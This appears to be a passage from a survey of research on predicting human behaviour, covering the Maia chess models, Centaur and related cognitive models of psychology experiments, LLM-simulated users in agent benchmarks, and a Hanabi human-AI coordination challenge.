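Lichess gives each player a rating, and a player rated 200 points above their opponent should win about 75% of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used behaviour cloning to train nine networks, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They measured move accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. They excluded opening moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock.

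Each of the nine Maia networks predicted moves best for players rated close to those it had learned from, with peak accuracies of 51% to 53%. Programs that play to win were less accurate. Stockfish, one of the strongest, matched 33% to 41% of people's moves, and Leela, which learned by self-play, matched at most 46%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched weakened it without making it play more like a human. For players rated 1900, near-optimal play therefore predicted almost half of all moves, and learning from 12 million human games added about seven percentage points.

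A rating doesn't distinguish one 1500-rated player from another. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to model individuals by taking the network for 1900-rated players and fine-tuning all its weights on one person's games.

| Games by the player | Accuracy of the nearest Maia | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
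| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, which is plausible because 1,000 games contain only about 40,000 usable positions, while the network has about 10 million weights. They suggest pooling data across players as a remedy.

### One model steered by rating

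*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. Each of 11 rating ranges has an embedding, a learned list of numbers similar to the latent vectors for simulated partners. The network receives this embedding along with the position, and the embedding changes which features of the position influence the prediction. This lets the network learn the rules and common patterns once, from 169 million games, so the embeddings only have to encode how players at different ratings differ.

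Maia-2 averaged 53.3% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the best of the nine networks. On another test set, it reduced perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so a value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four moves. Maia-2's predictions also changed more smoothly with rating. The probability of the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating to the highest in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks.

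Maia-2 receives only the current position, which makes training faster. Tang and colleagues thought earlier moves had little influence, although the first Maia had gained about three percentage points when given the previous 12 moves.

### How Maia4All adapts to a new player

With this design, an engineer could model a new player by keeping the network fixed and adjusting only the embedding's 128 numbers. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), this barely improved the predictions. Maia-2 had been trained to distinguish only 11 groups, so its weights were not very responsive to differences between individuals. The paper's method, Maia4All, therefore prepares the network before adjusting the embedding.

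The method starts with prototypes, which are players with many recorded games. The researchers took the 100 most active players of 2023 in each of the 11 rating ranges, 1,100 people in total, with up to about 2,500 games each. They gave each prototype a separate embedding, initially a copy of the one for the player's rating. They then trained the shared weights and all the embeddings together by behaviour cloning, with each player's embedding as an extra input.

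The researchers then train a second network to recognise the prototypes. It receives a collection of one player's moves, each shown as the position before and after, and gives a probability for each of the 1,100 prototypes. They know who made the moves, so they can train the network like any other classifier.

This matching network processes a new player's few games and picks out the prototypes the player most resembles. The player's embedding starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings. For example, if the network gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two prototypes whose first numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, the new embedding's first number starts at 0.4. In partial pooling terms, this average is a population mean taken over similar people only.

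Finally, the new player's embedding is fine-tuned on their own moves while the shared weights stay fixed.

### Why recognising a player is easier than predicting one

Matching means choosing among 1,100 fixed prototypes, and every recorded move helps to narrow the choice. About ten independent yes-or-no facts would be enough to single one out. Move prediction, by contrast, needs a new answer for every position, and players rarely see the same position twice after the opening. The matching network identified the right prototype 89% of the time from only 800 positions, or about 20 games. A new player has no correct match, but the network can still find people who play similarly.

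In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues had already identified players from their moves alone, using a network trained on 16,181 players. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that the network did much worse when trained on only a few hundred players, or on stronger players, who play more alike.

The choice of prototypes also affects Maia4All's accuracy, which fell when they came from only weak, only average or only strong players. More prototypes cover more styles but make matching harder, so Tang and colleagues settled on 100 per rating range.

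Freezing the shared weights helped when there was little data on the new player, but not when there was a lot. With 800 positions, freezing them gave an accuracy of 53.2% and a perplexity of 4.30, compared with 53.0% and 4.38 when fine-tuning could change them too. Training fewer weights probably reduced overfitting, as with the frozen layers in Overcooked. With 20,000 positions, accuracy was 53.7% when the weights were frozen and 54.0% when they could change, because there was enough data to learn things about the player that the embedding could not express.

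### Results with twenty games

The researchers tested the method on 110 players who were not prototypes, with 2,048 later positions from each.

| Method | Accuracy, 20 games | Perplexity, 20 games | Accuracy, 500 games | Perplexity, 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of the nine Maia networks | 51.3% | 5.45 | 51.3% | 5.45 |
| Maia-2, using only the player's rating | 51.5% | 4.53 | 51.5% | 4.53 |
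| Maia-2, fine-tuned directly | 51.9% | 4.50 | 52.0% | 4.49 |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 4.42 | 53.1% | 4.31 |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 4.30 | 53.7% | 4.23 |

With 20 games, direct fine-tuning added 0.4 percentage points to Maia-2's accuracy. Preparing the network with prototypes added another 0.6 points, and starting from similar players added another 0.7. With 500 games, starting from similar players added slightly less, 0.6 points, as one would expect of a prior.

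The prepared network needs a suitable embedding. With only the embedding for the player's rating and no fine-tuning, its accuracy was 50.1%, lower than that of the original Maia-2. The prototype average alone raised accuracy to 51.7%, and fine-tuning on the 20 games raised it further.

The test players were probably not typical newcomers. The researchers also ran the method with about 2,500 games from each, apparently all from the same year, so these were very active players whose records the researchers had cut to 20 games. The prototypes were very active too. Someone who has played only 20 games may resemble the prototypes less, and may still be improving quickly.

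### Does a gain of under two percentage points matter?

No model can predict close to 100% of a player's moves, because the same person may choose different moves in the same position. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that even small gains are significant, and say that 2.5 percentage points is about half the gap between Stockfish and the first Maia. In the 2020 results, however, that gap was over 11 points, so 2.5 points is less than a quarter of it.

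Small differences in accuracy add up over many moves. In the 2022 study, a fine-tuned model typically predicted about 55% of its own player's moves correctly and 50% of someone else's. In a game with 40 usable positions, that means 22 correct predictions instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 100 games, it means 2,200 instead of 2,000, when chance would usually shift the total by only about 30. When the researchers ran all 400 individual models on 100 games and chose the most accurate one, they identified the player 98% of the time. Using only blunders worked slightly better, so people's mistakes seem to be especially distinctive.

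With 20 games from a player, Maia4All correctly predicts 0.7 more moves per game than Maia-2. The improvement in perplexity is more informative, because it also reflects changes in the probabilities of moves that the model did not rank first. The drop from 4.53 to 4.30 makes the actual moves of a 40-move game about eight times as probable under the individual model as under Maia-2. This difference would hardly matter to an agent that only needs to guess the next move, but it might help a tutor looking for a student's recurring mistakes.

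### What the 250-fold saving leaves out

Tang and colleagues describe their method as 250 times more data-efficient than earlier work, because it needs 20 games where the 2022 method needed 5,000. Both methods gain about 1.8 percentage points, but the exact factor is uncertain. The 2022 study reported no results between 1,000 and 5,000 games, so its method may start to help with somewhat fewer than 5,000. It also used an older base model and different players, and Tang and colleagues did not run the 2022 method for comparison. Needing fewer games is still very useful, because a person would need about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

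The figure of twenty counts only the new player's games. The 1,100 prototypes supplied up to 2.75 million games, equivalent to 5,000 from each of 550 people, and Maia-2 had already learned from 169 million. This data from other players is why the new player can supply so few games. The approach suits a website with millions of users and free recordings of their games. A company that makes kitchen robots would first have to record a large number of cooks, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that newer fields may have no such prototypes.

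They also tried the idea on writing, where books provide plenty of data. They adapted a language model to 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and used similar authors as the starting point for 30 less familiar ones. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each new author, this starting point improved predictions of the author's text for 22 of the 30, but average perplexity fell only from 16.8 to 16.5.

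Omi and colleagues used a different method that depends just as much on other people's data. Their network has a set of small weight changes that all players share, and each player's style vector determines how to mix them. With 244 million chess games by 47,864 players, about 5,100 each, the style vectors raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. In Rocket League, a football video game played with cars, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1% with only 100 five-minute games from each of 2,000 players. But the base model had learned from over 800,000 players.

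### Is move accuracy the right measure of style?

Move accuracy does not reward a model for reproducing a player's mix of openings. If a player uses one opening 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a model that always plays the first is right 60% of the time, while a model that varies as the player does is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, proposed comparing whole distributions of moves. They compressed the board before and after each move into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells, and counted how many of a player's moves fell into each. They then compared the model's counts with the player's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The divergence was at most 0.069 between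 two sets of games by the same player and at least 0.101 between games by different players.

They fitted embeddings for 16 famous players on top of a frozen Maia-2, then added a search that looks ahead before choosing a move.

| Model | Move accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With a personal embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With a personal embedding and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

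By the new measure, the model that predicted moves worst reproduced the player's style most faithfully. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may have spread the moves more evenly over the map. The measure also ignores which position each move belongs to, so a model could match the overall distribution while choosing the wrong move in nearly every position. This makes it a poor substitute for prediction error, because a collaborative agent has to know what its partner will do in the current situation. Cross-entropy already accounts for the player with two openings. It is 0.67 for a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.23 for one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05.

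### Newer models and encounters between them

Improving the model of the whole population has so far brought a larger gain than adapting a model to one person with only a few games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test set where Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Maia-3 has a new network design and also receives the seven previous positions, which improved its predictions substantially. Those positions may already contain some of what Maia4All learns from earlier games, so Maia4All's gain might be smaller on top of Maia-3. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a frozen Maia-3 with a 32-number embedding for each player. Maia-3 already accounts for the player's rating, so the embedding only needs to capture preferences, not strength.

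*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether a model of a person stays accurate when that person meets someone new. Hanna modelled eight elite players using only their games against players outside the group, then had the models play one another and compared those games with 1,609 real ones between the same eight players. Giving each player a personal embedding brought the shares of wins, draws and losses slightly closer to those in the real games but barely changed the openings. Adjusting the probabilities of the five likeliest moves made the openings more realistic but barely changed the shares of wins, draws and losses.

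For openings, Hanna measured the share of games that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The second method reduced this share from 0.55 to 0.44. Even a perfect model would have scored about 0.32, because some pairs had played as few as 25 real games. Still, of all 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. Engineers need this kind of transfer when they record people with one robot and then give them another, but elite chess players are a narrow test of it.

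### Has any of this helped the person?

None of these studies shows that an individual model improved the modelled person's play or made teaching more effective. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* proposes looking for mistakes that a player's own model predicts but the general Maia model does not. Other people at the same level avoid these characteristic mistakes, so the player should be able to correct them. The researchers did not build a tutor that uses this method or try one with students.

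In the Maia-2 study, people played on Lichess against either the first Maia or Maia-2. They asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games with Maia-2 and 40.3% of games with the first Maia. The rematch rate measures how willing people were to play again. Neither model was adapted to the individual player.

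## Language models trained on psychology experiments

Few tasks have as many recordings as online chess, but psychologists have recorded how people choose, learn and remember in many small laboratory tasks. A model trained on all of these might predict behaviour in a task it was not trained on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, Centaur, by fine-tuning a language model on data from psychology experiments.

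### Building Centaur

The researchers rewrote the data from 160 experiments as text. The resulting data set, Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each document is one person's complete session, with the instructions, everything the person saw, the keys they pressed and any feedback. In one experiment, people choose between lotteries by pressing a letter. Slightly reworded from an example that Binz and colleagues give, a trial looks like this:

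> Lottery N: 4 points with a chance of 80%, otherwise nothing. Lottery U: 3 points for certain. You press [U].

Lottery N pays 3.2 points on average, but this person preferred a certain 3 points. The model takes all the text up to the opening bracket as input and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training counted only the loss on people's responses, so it did not teach the model to write instructions or predict which lotteries come next.

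Centaur started from Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The researchers froze Llama's weights and added a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input **X** by a matrix of weights **W**, the new output is

**XW** + α**XL**<sub>1</sub>**L**<sub>2</sub>,

where α sets the strength of the correction and **L**<sub>1</sub> and **L**<sub>2</sub> are narrow matrices. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, **W** has 64 million weights. With a width of 8, which Binz and colleagues used, the two narrow matrices have only 128,000 between them. This width is the adapter's rank. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting.

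The table gives the cross-entropy on people not in the training data. The last column is for models that psychologists designed for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
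| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A cross-entropy of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur predicted better than those models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison slightly favours Centaur, because each of the psychologists' models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a person's habits using their earlier choices in the session.

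### Centaur as a prior

An engineer with a new task could describe it in words and use Centaur to predict what a person would do. The probabilities it gives before the person has acted would be the prior. The engineer would then add each observed choice to the text, and the next prediction would depend on it too, much as the transformer trained on simulated Overcooked players updated its predictions during a game. With a few recordings, the engineer could also fine-tune the model further.

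Binz and colleagues used Centaur to refine a theory of how people choose, with data from fewer than 100 participants. Each participant chose between two products, which four experts of differing reliability had rated positively or negatively. Another language model proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. In the cases that only Centaur predicted correctly, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of the two strategies then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Finding such gaps in a theory normally requires a large data set from the same experiment, to train a network whose predictions can be compared with the theory's.

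But the experiment is part of Psych-101, the dataset Centaur was trained on, so only the test participants were new to the model. The researchers also did not measure how many observations the prior replaces, which Bourgin and colleagues did measure for networks pretrained on theory-generated choices.

### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) asked whether the model has to be so large. They trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101, and varied adapter size and the amount of data separately.

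Model size hardly mattered for predicting new people in familiar experiments. Training reduced the cross-entropy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, and using a 14-billion-parameter model instead reduced it by only another 0.019. With an adapter of rank 32 or more, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur (0.524). That reproduction used rank 8, so a 70-billion-parameter model with a larger adapter might still do somewhat better.

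Adding more data from the same experiments also had diminishing returns. Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the amount four times. The doublings reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The full data set reduced it by 0.138 in total, so the first sixteenth must have supplied about two thirds of the reduction. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so these figures measure the value of adding people, not new kinds of task.

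The models differed far more on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first row of the table covers the eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly.

| | New people, familiar experiments | Unfamiliar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of eight trained models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best model without training on Psych-101 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

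The largest model in each family predicted the unfamiliar experiments best. Most of the small trained models predicted them less well than a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on psychology experiments. A robot could run a small model if its task resembled one in the training data, but few collaborative tasks do.

### Assistant training makes models less like people

Companies turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and reason correctly. People often don't reason correctly, so this training could make a model worse at predicting them. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

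In almost every comparison across three open model families, the base model predicted people better than the version trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The differences were small, with an average effect size of 0.11 for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. An effect size of 0.11 means that the average loss rose by 11% of its standard deviation.

The gap has grown, however. In the Qwen family, instruction training had an effect of 0.02 in the second generation and 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models became better at predicting people. The models' top choices matched people's less often after instruction training, so overconfidence in the most likely answer cannot alone explain the gap. The largest losses were in experiments on language and reasoning, where training for correct answers may remove common human errors.

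Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on experiments outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28. However, engineers who want a simulated person usually take the assistant version, because it is easier to use and often the only one available.

### A small model built from psychological principles

Two of Centaur's developers, Binz and Schulz (2026), have since argued in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* that most of these choices can be predicted without a large model or knowledge from the internet. Their model, CORE, combines the long-established ideas that people store associations in memory, forget them gradually, and learn mainly from what surprises them.

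CORE reads the text of a session as a sequence of speech sounds and passes it through a stack of memory layers. Reduced to a single stored number, each layer's update is

new memory = α × old memory + β × (input − α × old memory),

where α is the share that survives forgetting and β is the learning rate. Suppose the memory expects a slot machine to pay 4 points and the machine pays 10. With no forgetting and a learning rate of 0.5, the expectation rises to 7. If only 90% of the old memory survives, it rises to 6.8. CORE calculates both numbers afresh from the current input, so it can learn quickly in one situation and slowly in another.

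Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in which people pressed buttons. On new sessions, its total prediction error was 20% lower than that of a transformer of similar design and 33% lower than that of Centaur, which has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters. CORE beat the transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47. The transformer is the fairer comparison because CORE was trained on other sessions of the same experiments in Psych-201, while Centaur was trained only on Psych-101, which lacks some of those experiments.

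CORE also reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies when the researchers ran it as a simulated participant, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. CORE was trained only on experiments, so it lacks knowledge that people bring to them. It could probably learn how quickly a cook gives up on an empty onion box, but not that a cook who picks up a knife is about to chop something, which a language model is more likely to have learned.

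### Do the models use the task or only past choices?

If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model using only that fact has a cross-entropy of 0.50, without any information about what the choices involve. That is better than the psychologists' models, which average 0.56.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in participants' earlier choices. When they removed the task and left the earlier choices, Centaur still predicted better than the psychologists' models. In other tasks, it did poorly when they removed the earlier choices.

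Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models in all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and in two when they left only the sequence of key presses. They then replaced the instructions with an instruction to answer J every time. A model that followed it would have predicted people's responses very badly, but Centaur again outperformed the psychologists' models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, though they note that it predicted best with the original text and so does use some of the context.

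The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. The rest of the text showed the person pressing other keys too, so they were plainly not following the instruction. Ignoring it would be a sensible way to predict their next choice.

Oh and Gobet replied with a broader test of eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They removed the instructions first. Next they also masked the content of what people saw and the feedback they received, for example by writing "some points" instead of the number. Finally they removed these sentences altogether and left only the choices. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

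retention = (ln *k* − loss after removal) / (ln *k* − original loss),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the loss from guessing. With two options, guessing gives 0.69. If removing something raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.50, retention is 0.76.

| What the model received | Retention | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | – |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 12.5% |
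| Content of stimuli and feedback masked as well | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| Past choices only | −0.26 | 11.7% |

The paper's summary describes the masking as destroying 75.7% of what the models had learned, but that figure is a share of the whole fall from 1.00 to −0.26. Masking removed 96% of the models' original advantage over guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough in most experiments. Oh and Gobet accept that they are enough in some, including the two where Xie and Zhu had found them to be.

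A negative retention means the models did worse than guessing. Missing information alone should not cause this, since a model can still assign equal probability to every option. The masked text was probably so unlike the training data that the models made confident mistakes, in which case the test overstates how much they depend on the content. Training a separate model on past choices alone would show more directly how much those choices can predict.

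A second test avoids this problem. The researchers shuffled the order of a person's earlier trials 50 times and checked whether the prediction changed. They found that the trained models had learned when order matters. The models' predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, in which the order carries no information, but did change in a task where each offer depends on the person's last answer.

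Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They argue that good predictions do not show that a model works as the mind does. They gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks, without training them on it, and in some comparisons those models predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A collaborative agent needs only good predictions, and past choices help it make them because they reveal a partner's habits. But a model that uses only past choices will fail when the situation changes, like the neural network that kept making the same predictions about a driver when the robot changed its plan.

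### From laboratory choices to reading code

Most of Psych-101 covers one person learning or deciding alone. Little of it resembles a shared kitchen, where two people work at the same time towards the same goal. Binz and colleagues also note that the participants came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that the format excludes experiments that cannot be put into words.

The closest test on a practical task concerns how programmers understand code. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, collected data from nine earlier studies in which people worked out what a program would print, judged how readable it was or looked for errors. Centaur had not been trained on any such task. Its average cross-entropy was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, and its predictions were significantly better in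 seven of the nine studies, though the effect was small (0.17). In a study with only yes-or-no answers, where guessing gives 0.69, Centaur scored 0.46 and Llama 0.62.

These results are also relevant to the dispute over shortcuts. Centaur's lead over Llama grew to 0.43 when the researchers removed a person's earlier answers, and shrank to 0.13 when they removed either the code or the task description. Centaur therefore relied less than Llama on earlier answers and gained more from the task itself. Some of its advantage was more trivial. It had learned to predict one-letter answers, and it did much better than Llama even with all the information removed.

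Centaur did worst relative to Llama on code with confusing constructions that programmers tend to misread. A coding assistant would most need to know what its user will misunderstand in this kind of code. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that such models could estimate which code is hard to understand, but they did not build an assistant that uses the predictions.

### Language models in place of real users

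Most simulated users are ordinary AI assistants prompted with a description of a person. Two studies replaced the simulated users with real people in a benchmark where a customer asks an AI agent to change an order or a flight.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* combines six measures of similarity to real users into a score out of 100. Four cover behaviour, such as politeness and reactions to mistakes, one covers how users rate the agent, and one covers how often the agent succeeds. For example, if people were polite in 20% of messages and the simulated user in 60%, the politeness score would be 50. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best of the 31 simulated users scored 76.0. The simulated users were weakest on style, and GPT-5.1 also rated the agent too highly, by 18% of the scale overall.

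Four of the simulated users were models fine-tuned to behave like people. They scored between 47 and 67, below the best general models. They may have fallen short of Centaur's success because most of them were small and their training data did not come from customers with these tasks. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that such a mismatch between training data and task would reduce the performance of small models most.

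Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%, so a benchmark score depends partly on which model simulates the user. They then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user to those where it always had. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45%.

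The averages are similar even though the simulation made large errors in opposite directions. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with only 39% of people. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31%. Part of this second gap probably comes from selecting tasks by their simulated results, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth attempt. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), a difference that tests with a single simulated customer would not show.

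Both studies used people who were acting out a written role. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested systems that gradually learn a user's preferred writing style, and compared 30 human users with GPT-4o simulating the user. GPT-4o's writing and judgements lacked depth and did not match people's behaviour accurately. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the task is closer to real collaboration because the system has to adapt to one person over repeated interactions.

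A language model can also be the partner. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) studied a game in which players describe things to each other and can develop a shared shorthand. In one experiment, 142 people played with another person, with GPT-5, or with GPT-5 instructed to use analogies, keep descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on.

The instructions made the messages about as short as those between two people, and players were more accurate than with ordinary GPT-5. Of the people who played with the model given these instructions, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% for ordinary GPT-5 and 84% for real people. Yet players rated human partners higher on every question in the final survey. Matching the typical length of human messages is evidently easier than developing a shorthand that suits a particular partner.

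### Predicting a group and predicting one person

Most of these results concern groups. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur simulate whole experiments, it reproduced the variation among people as well as their average behaviour. In one task, some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever earned a reward, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture.

A model can predict a group's choices perfectly and still contain no information specific to the next person. Like the firm-habits prior in the cook example, an accurate model of the group helps the agent learn quickly from a new person's choices, but the agent has to see some of those choices first.

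A description of the person does not seem to be a substitute for observing their behaviour. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues put facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results before each session. These facts barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions (effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02), even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. The sessions also contained the person's earlier choices, which may already have revealed most of what such facts could add. A description might still help with the first predictions, before the agent has seen the person do anything.

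These models also cannot learn how one person's behaviour carries over between tasks. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks individuals across experiments. A model trained on them may learn that some people avoid risky lotteries and that some hesitate before switching to a new option, but not whether these are the same people. An agent that had watched someone choose lotteries would therefore have little basis for predicting how long that person would wait at a narrow passage. Oh and Gobet call for data sets in which the same people complete several tasks.

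## The Hanabi challenge: learning from 3,079 human games

Most of the researchers discussed so far used all the human data they could get, but *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits it. Entrants get 3,079 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and must build an agent that plays well with human proxies trained on nearly 50 times as many games.

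Hanabi players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and each stack runs from 1 to 5. Players see one another's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Discarding a card earns a token back. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and in the challenge a team that loses all three scores zero.

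### Why Hanabi players need conventions

A player who learns only that a card is red can rarely play it safely, so experienced players agree on what hints imply. The community on the Hanab Live website teaches a set of rules called the H-Group conventions. Under these rules, a player who has to discard chooses the oldest card that no hint has pointed to. A hint that includes this card may therefore mean "keep it", while a hint that leaves it out means one particular card is playable now or soon. An agent could invent many other conventions that work just as well, but they would be useless with people who use these.

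Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people read into hints. For every card played in 425 two-player games from the website, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than calculated. The actual failure rate was 5.3%, but it would have been 15.6% if players had always chosen the card with the lowest calculated risk. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce such a gap, so it doesn't all come from taught conventions.

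People lose much of this advantage with some partners. In older recordings of people playing with three AI agents, the cards people played had a similar literal risk with each agent, between 38% and 41%. But 14.4% of those cards failed with the best agent, compared with 34.4% with the agent that chose hints without considering how the person would respond.

### Released games and hidden proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the same website. They released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, and withheld the other 144,500 or so. For their own entries, they trained on 1,000 games for each number of players and used the rest of the released games to choose between versions. The players were good, averaging 23.4 points in the released two-player games, and no game in the full data set scored zero.

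The researchers used the full data to build two human proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games, and they keep these proxies on their own server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games for each player count. This prevents them from adjusting an agent to the proxies over many attempts. An optional second part measures how well the agent predicts human actions in games that only the team has seen.

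*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) also uses the released games as a second sample of human play, to check its measurements of people's conventions.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The proxies began as behavioural-cloning models with a memory of the game so far. The researchers shuffled the colours at random during training, a simple way to get more from the data. Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so one recorded game can stand for up to 120 games with different colours.

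The two-player clones predicted about two thirds of human actions correctly, but when they played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%. The recordings come from strong players and contain few games that went badly, so the clones probably had little chance to learn how to recover.

To repair the clones, Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further by self-play. Ordinary self-play would have replaced the human conventions with a private code, so they added a KL penalty for moving away from the original clone. Training minimises

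loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL(clone ‖ agent),

KL(clone ‖ agent) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *c*(*a*) ln(*c*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)).

Here *c*(*a*) and *p*(*a*) are the probabilities that the clone and the agent give to action *a*, and the penalty is averaged over the situations that arise in play. Suppose the clone gives probabilities of 0.7 to a hint, 0.2 to a discard and 0.1 to playing a card. An agent that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.03, while one that gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 has a penalty of 1.90. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, from 0 for pure self-play to 1 for pure imitation. The proxies used weights between 0.1 and 0.3.

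This training cut the share of zero-score games to 0.1% or less with two players and to 0.2% and 0.3% with three. Average three-player scores rose from 5 and 7 points to about 21. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of human actions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers started several two-player agents from the same clone and varied only the weight. The table shows how well each agent predicted people and how well it played in 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

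| Weight λ | Human actions predicted correctly | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

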